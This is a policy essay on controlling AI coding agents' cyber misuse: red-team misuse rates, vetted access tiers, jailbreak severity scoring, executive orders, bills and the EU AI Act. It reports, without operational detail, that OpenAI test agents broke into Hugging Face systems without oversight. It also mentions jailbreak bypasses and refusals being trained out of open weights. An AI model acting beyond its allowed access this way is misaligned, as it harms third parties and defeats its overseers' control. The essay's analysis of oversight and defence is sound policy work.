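Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, agree that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They work for Scale AI, which tests models. On 1,849 misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Those prompts were all attempts at misuse, so the results don't measure how often the models refuse legitimate requests, which Oathout and colleagues also count as a failure.

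The last row of the table supports vetting. If honest professionals can verify their identity and move to a less filtered service, attackers will make up a larger share of the unverified users still asking for exploits, so blocking those users will disrupt legitimate work less.

### Vetted access at Anthropic

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more in June, on condition that they met its security requirements. A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams.

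Anthropic merged the two in October. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. Both figures are the company's own, and Anthropic (2026) conceded that the work had not yet reduced the risk of attacks enough.

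The merged programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out. All of them include Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | What applicants must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Identity, a description of their security work and, for organisations, secure accounts | Two days |
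| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit writing | The same, plus background checks on staff and evidence of testing work | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | None |

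The volunteer who maintains the picture program could apply for Defense Access with a paid account, a passport or other photo ID, and possibly a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one must show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done testing work in the past twelve months.

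Anthropic and the US government jointly decide who gets Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids some activity at every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It also normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can check for misuse.

Anthropic may refuse an applicant who has a genuine security job. It considers whether somebody could divert the abilities to other uses or force the applicant to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Export licensing officers consider much the same risks. But License Exception ACE lets most private companies in friendly countries receive a listed attack tool without applying for a licence, so Anthropic's check on those companies is stricter than the government's. It is also less formal, since Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its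 sole discretion and lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a wider one named Daybreak. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and for evidence that they are trustworthy. Both individuals and companies can apply, but approval is not automatic. OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which a well-known security company can show more easily than a hospital's only IT technician.

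Approved users get fewer refusals on approved tasks, but filters still block requests that could support real harm. According to IT Brief New Zealand, individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security, and organisations can instead attest that their staff log in by a method that resists phishing. Without these protections, an attacker who steals a vetted tester's password also gets the tester's permissions.

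OpenAI is more selective about who can use its strongest specialised models. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, went first to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses a different risk from vetting, since an honest tester's agent can still attack a system whose owner never agreed to the test.

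### Removing hacking from the training data

Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on filters or vetting. Instead, it removed hacking material from the training data. The model's failure rate on one hacking test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed about four tasks in five.

Removing hacking skills from a model has one advantage over a filter, because the change stays with the weights when someone downloads them. But it affects defenders as well as attackers, and a defender can't get the skills back by proving their identity to Moonshot. Either could restore some of the skills by training the model further on hacking material. An attacker may not even need to, because a harness can give the agent security manuals to read while it works. Removal would probably limit a model that had to answer from memory more than an agent that can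 look things up and test what it tries.

### Scoring jailbreaks

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Two weeks after the order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still described the severity of the Fable 5 bypass as contested. Anthropic was drafting a four-part scale with other companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

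| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work to find | Already public |

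The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would now rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

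Amazon's examples would probably rate CJS-0 too, since weaker models could reproduce them. That rating would have given Commerce a reason to hold back in June, but a score for capability gain reflects only the targets someone has tried.

The jailbreak scale also gives less weight to novices than the companies' own safety policies do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that those policies mostly focus on the risk that AI will help people with little skill carry out serious attacks. On the scale, a technique that helps only novices scores lower for capability gain than one that helps experts, even though filters and vetting probably hold novices back the most.

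Who scores a jailbreak's severity also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave says that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they find, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. A shared scale would give testers and companies common terms, but a company that scores its own jailbreaks could still understate their severity.

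By November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the forum proposed a CVSS-style system based on capability gains, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy the jailbreak. The industry would be grading jailbreaks of its own products under a system it proposed, and a low rating wouldn't stop a government from acting on a jailbreak.

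### What small defenders lose

Katie Moussouris, who had opposed the June order, also criticised the terms on which Fable 5 returned. The new classifier raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she points out that this is defenders' daily work. Defenders whose requests trip the filter get the weaker Opus 4.8. She expected that most organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos, while attackers would keep using GPT-5.5, open-weight models and foreign models. She would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to stop defenders or waste computing power.

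Her strongest argument is that vetting is harder on volunteers than on large companies. A large company can employ someone to complete the application, but a volunteer may not know that a vetting programme exists. She doesn't count how much defensive work the filters stop, though, and Anthropic has the logs needed to do so.

Security companies that use the models gave CyberScoop a milder account in July, saying that guardrails hinder defensive work but don't really prevent it. Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx complained that OpenAI's product would scan only files on the user's own machine, not code stored on services such as GitHub. For him, the limit ruled out large-scale use because his company works with thousands of organisations whose code is spread across the internet.

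Providers respond that defenders should get the strongest models, but only after vetting. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's general models deliberately block most cyber work, and that the company is still trying to reduce false alarms for secure coding. The October tiers answer part of Moussouris's criticism, because an individual maintainer can now apply for a Mythos model. Anthropic also offers free, regular scans of open-source projects with its strongest models, and sends engineers and threat research to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

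Approval can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked under the earlier programme one morning and approved the same afternoon. Defense Access covers incident response, where delay does the most damage, and its two-day target is far shorter than the weeks Microsoft feared under the 2015 export proposal. Red Team reviews, however, were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

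Two gaps still affect small defenders. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so an independent researcher can use Mythos to check whether a flaw is real but not to develop an exploit, even though a working exploit is often the best proof. Approval also normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a contractor who looks after the computers of several small clinics needs separate approval to use the model on their behalf. The clinics probably have no security staff who could apply instead.

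### Could identity checks become a legal duty?

Banks have a legal duty to identify people who open accounts and to report suspicious transactions. A similar law for coding agents could require providers to identify all customers, or only those who want help with exploits. Irregular's advice from 2024 supports the narrower version. Irregular recommended verification for techniques above some level of complexity, because the people who need expert techniques mostly work for known organisations that can pass the checks.

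A narrow duty would make something like the existing vetting programmes compulsory. Providers could not win customers by skipping the checks, and rejected applicants might get published criteria and a right of appeal. But an identity check is less useful to a provider than to a bank, because a bank can follow money between named accounts, while a customer can copy an exploit out of a session and give it to anybody. The check also wouldn't distinguish the maintainer from the stranger who wants to keep only the crashing test, since both could have genuine passports. It helps mainly after misuse, when police can connect a log to a person and a banned customer can't return with a new email address. Criminals would also use stolen or borrowed identities, as they do with banks.

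Checking every user's identity would mean collecting documents from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom only want help with ordinary code or office work. It would also make nationality rules like the one in the June order easier to obey. With passports on file, Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, although it also accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Governments could then issue narrower orders, but they might also issue them more often.

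Vetting does not cover open-weight models because their users need no account. A law could still apply to some of the companies that host the largest of these models for customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* already calls for governments to set security requirements for such hosts, as well as for developers, companies that offer AI applications, and users. Those requirements concern protecting systems, but lawmakers could add customer checks for hosts.

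A legal duty to vet users and filter requests would not bind hosts in countries without a similar law, or anyone running a smaller model on a private machine. If the duty applied only to closed models, it would give customers who dislike the checks, including honest ones, a reason to move to models without them.

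## Proposals for government review, licensing and new liability law

Providers design their own filters and vetting programmes and can loosen them at any time. Governments have started to add their own checks on the models behind coding agents, and lawmakers have proposed more. Most of these rules apply to a model because it is very capable or took a great deal of computing power to train, and hardly any depend on whether a product is a hacking tool.

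### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can attack computers, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold after consulting other officials.

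The threshold measures ability, so officials don't have to decide what a developer designed a model for. That question makes the export list hard to apply to coding agents. A general agent and a purpose-built exploit generator with the same score would get the same treatment. The agencies also have to maintain the tests, so they can replace one that becomes too easy, as ExploitBench has.

Passing the threshold creates no duty for the developer. The developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it, and help to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the cut the most significant change and a compromise between the administration's security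 and anti-regulation factions. Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Voluntary testing began before the order. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

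Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, considers it significant that an intelligence agency, not a civilian one, has the leading role. Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets classified criteria, and the public can't comment on them. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

Officials could publish the kinds of ability they measure without giving much away. Outsiders could then check whether rival companies get the same treatment, which they could not do in June. There is a case for keeping the test tasks themselves secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and a catalogue of the hardest attacks would help attackers.

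Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. A&O Shearman points out that this creates no new crimes. The thief who attacked the freight company had already broken the law, and prosecutors would still have to find him. The instruction also doesn't make it easier to prosecute OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still requires intentional access.

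### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials went through the resulting framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’*, that the officials did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

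Most public information about Washington's AI rulebook comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Companies are expected to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's staff may have only limited use of it.

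Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Moonshot submit Kimi K3.1 Pro. American open-weight developers are therefore unsure whether they may submit a model. Some would welcome the lighter burden, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the large companies gain from being the ones that have read the rules.

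The smaller labs' complaint is serious. A company can't prepare for a test it has never seen, and a trusted partner that sells security services gets a new model before its competitors do. A&O Shearman found no criteria in the order for choosing such partners. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the text (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing the selection criteria would answer much of the complaint without revealing anything about the classified tests.

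### How voluntary is the review?

On 26 June, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and the model went on general sale the next day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes this as in effect a licence, backed by the threat of an order like the one against Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion on 26 June.

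Neither group can point to a company that refused a review and suffered for it. Anthropic's dispute was over a jailbreak in a model already on sale. But Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that his office had tools to use against developers who stay outside the scheme, and a developer would be foolish to ignore him. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put top models through the reviews, which the Commerce Department manages.

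Courts could also unintentionally give the framework legal force. Ropes & Gray expects widely adopted voluntary schemes to become a standard of care, the level of caution that negligence law requires. The freight company's lawyers could then argue that a careful provider would have submitted its model for review and that this one didn't. The provider would have trouble rebutting this if the judge could not see what the review involved.

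The review also gives defenders only a modest head start. GPT-5.6 was limited to chosen partners for thirteen days. Even the full 30 days is short compared with the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up, though it is long enough to patch some widely used programs if officials or partners use the model to look for flaws. The review would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because the review takes place shortly before a release and OpenAI never planned to release its prototype. The reported limits on staff access restrict a company's internal use of its own model, but only for a few weeks and after most testing is over.

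### A power to block a release

Days before the June export order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a binding government check on frontier models. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" a model's release if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Lutnick's letter blocked deployment without the outside assessment or the protection.

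An assessor who looked only at hacking ability would have to fail most new leading models, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved Britain's hardest cyber range in every run. Amodei's test would therefore also have to assess safeguards. The same model might then pass as a hosted service but fail as a download, because users can train the refusals out of published weights. A power to block releases would burden American open-weight developers most, and it could not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing.

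The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones. It wants the government to disclose each use of the power, courts to review it, and perhaps Congress to be able to override it. It says the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. It worries most that a president could secretly approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's. Requiring published reasons would have helped in June, when Lutnick gave none. Court review would help less unless judges could rule within days, as the Legion LegalTech suit showed.

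The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to release the largest models until they had taken part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Such a law would make review openly mandatory, but it would be easier to challenge in court. A requirement to get official approval before publishing weights resembles the encryption rules that a federal appeals panel called a prior restraint in *Bernstein*. A rule for hosted services would be less open to that objection, but it would not cover open weights.

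### The FRONTIER Act and the developer's size

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and other sponsors proposed in the House on 23 July, takes a milder approach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question its decisions. Because the duties depend on size, a large developer would presumably not escape them by publishing its weights.

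Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under this approach, officials would not have to decide whether a coding agent is an intrusion tool, and the duties could apply to everything the company does, including tests on prototypes that it never sells. An auditor checking how OpenAI ran its hacking tests might have asked in June why an agent had reached a place it should not have been. But a three-person firm that turns an open-weight model into an attack service would be too small for such a law, and a criminal seller would never register. Regulating by size would therefore leave small attack-tool businesses to the criminal law.

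Congress has not moved quickly. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group called it too weak (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At about the same time, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but Trump still opposed regulation.

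On 29 September, Trump announced an accord with company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also set up a task force, which has 120 days to make recommendations, so it should finish early in 2027. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. He is right about fixed test scores, but Congress could write the procedure into law and let an agency update the tests, as Trump's order does.

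Kupor and other officials also believe that audits and reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law comparable to those of ordinary oversight. Securities law protects investors, however, so it could punish a company for misleading its shareholders about a dangerous agent, but not for selling the agent after telling them about the danger.

### A public export listing and remote use

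Supporters of export controls could fix some of the faults of the June letter with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that no other entry describes. BIS can use it, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, when an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. The listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it. Exporters then need a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no other exceptions.

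In January 2020 BIS used the category for AI software, listing certain programs that train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The rule took effect at once and BIS accepted comments afterwards, so the need for speed does not explain why Lutnick relied on a private letter. A 0Y521 entry for models above a stated level of hacking ability would bind every American developer equally, and its terms would be public.

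An export control on the weights of general models would be less targeted than the existing controls on intrusion tools. License Exception ACE, which lets most private customers in friendly countries receive listed attack tools, would not apply to the weights. A Japanese bank could therefore receive a specialised penetration tester without a licence, but not the weights of a general model. BIS would have to add an exception or process many applications. Published weights would stay outside the rules, as they do now, unless BIS also changed the exclusion for published software.

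Listing a model would leave open whether a customer who uses it over the internet receives an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would settle that by extending export jurisdiction to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. If it became law and BIS listed a model like Fable 5, Commerce would have much firmer authority for an order like the one in June. People who objected to that order because it lacked legal authority might welcome the clarity, but it would leave those who objected to the order's effects worse off. Anthropic would still need to know where its customers came from, and would probably have to check their identities to find out.

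### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Courts would hear cases after a harm occurred, so no official would have to decide beforehand whether a coding agent is an intrusion tool.

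The freight company would gain most from the definition, because the provider could no longer argue that its agent is a service rather than a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive resolves the same question for claims by individuals. But the company would still have to identify the agent, prove a defect and overcome the argument that the attacker's crime, not the defect, caused its loss.

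The bill would require foreign developers to name an American agent who can accept legal papers. That would make a laboratory like Moonshot easier to sue, at least if it does business in the United States. A court could order it to pay, but collecting the money from China would be harder. A company that substantially changes a model would be liable for its own version, so a business that removed the refusals and sold the result could not simply blame the original developer. The bill would do little about criminals who do the same on hackers' forums, since victims can rarely find them. Congress had passed none of its broad AI proposals by mid-September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive.

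### Rules already in force for general models

Other lawmakers have already regulated general models without calling them hacking tools.

| Law | Who it applies to | What it covers on hacking | Who enforces it | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Large-scale cyberattacks that the model makes possible | European Commission | Included if the model has systemic risk |
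| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | State attorney general | Included, with no ban on release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Included, with no ban on release |
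| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Mainly covered by separate cybersecurity laws | Internet regulator and other ministries | Unclear for weights that users only download |

Under the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that details these duties, though Meta declined. The code names four risks, one of which is "cyber offence", which includes automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. Signatories must decide in advance how much of this risk they will accept, evaluate the model against that level, and report to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,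 and to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

The EU AI Act suits a coding agent better than an export list does, because the provider must consider the model's capabilities and safeguards together, and can keep selling the model in the meantime. Its weakness is that its threshold is based on computing power, which is easy to count but a poor guide to hacking ability. A smaller model trained for attacks could fall below 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only once it knows about it. Someone who modifies an existing model also rarely becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, that normally happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

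California's law covers a narrower range of dangers. Large developers must publish their plans for assessing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a plan need not address the risk of a gang directing an agent to shut down a power grid.

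The Hugging Face agents did act without oversight, but the damage was far below the limit. Under SB 53, developers must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. One provision of the law does address this kind of event, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

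New York's law requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days for most incidents. The future of both laws depends partly on the federal government. Ropes & Gray notes that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and the FRONTIER Act would replace those rules with uniform national standards.

China has no single AI law, and its existing rules restrict what people do with a coding agent's discoveries more tightly than they restrict the agent. Under the 2023 measures, companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion must register and pass a security assessment, which mainly covers the model's output. The older Cybersecurity Law forbids anyone to supply programs made specially for breaking into networks. That test is much like "specially designed", so it would not normally cover a general coding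 agent. Rules from 2021 require the maker of a flawed product to report the flaw to a ministry within two days, and forbid people to pass unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese programmer whose agent found the memory error in the picture program could tell the volunteer in Japan about it, but not a foreign security company.

### Defending the targets instead

Many critics of these schemes doubt that any government can control supply. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number, visit the warehouse and confirm that the buyer uses it as promised, but they have nothing comparable to inspect when a model runs in the cloud. The institute adds that foreign governments have good reason to build their own products after seeing Washington cut off a commercial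 one without explanation. Its researcher Adam Thierer told Fortune that the August framework was a de facto licensing regime more burdensome than anything under Biden.

The institute's argument about chokepoints is right for nationality rules and open weights, but it goes too far for closed models. The provider's servers are a chokepoint, as Anthropic showed when it switched off two models in an evening. A government can make a provider filter requests or close accounts without physical inspections, but it can't impose these controls on a user who already has the weights.

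Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform. For coding agents, resilience would mean removing the flaws that intrusions rely on and limiting the damage when an attacker gets in. Patching a server protects it equally against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a jailbroken Fable 5 and a laboratory's escaped test agent, and does not require anyone to define an intrusion tool or guess what a customer intends.

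Part of Trump's order already takes this approach. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 30 days to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches to release first. The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations would struggle to pass a provider's vetting on their own, and might not apply at all.

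Fixing software flaws is now harder than finding them. Anthropic's partners have verified many thousands, and each still needs someone to write, test and install a fix. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber incidents in the White House in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that the government's old process for deciding whether to keep an exploit secret could take days or weeks, which is too slow now that attackers use new flaws within minutes. A hospital that runs scanners on ten-year-old software may have no patch to install. To become resilient, it would need money for new equipment, which neither the clearinghouse nor a better coding agent would provide.

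Supporters of binding rules reply that better defences do not make a developer careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for the framework's publication, called it the "rulebook" for keeping companies from endangering the public and said it can't work if only those companies have read it. The Center for American Progress points to the models that broke into outside systems during tests over the summer. Hugging Face could perhaps have patched faster, but OpenAI was in a far better position to stop its own agents, and a duty to monitor tests would have cost less than hardening every company the agents might have attacked.

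That reply is persuasive for tests and other conduct inside a laboratory, where one company controls everything that matters. It is weaker for misuse by customers, because rules for American providers lose force each time an open-weight model catches up. Restrictions against such misuse are useful mainly because they give defenders time. The 30-day review will prevent few break-ins unless the clearinghouse gets hospitals and small utilities patched before the next comparable open-weight model comes out.
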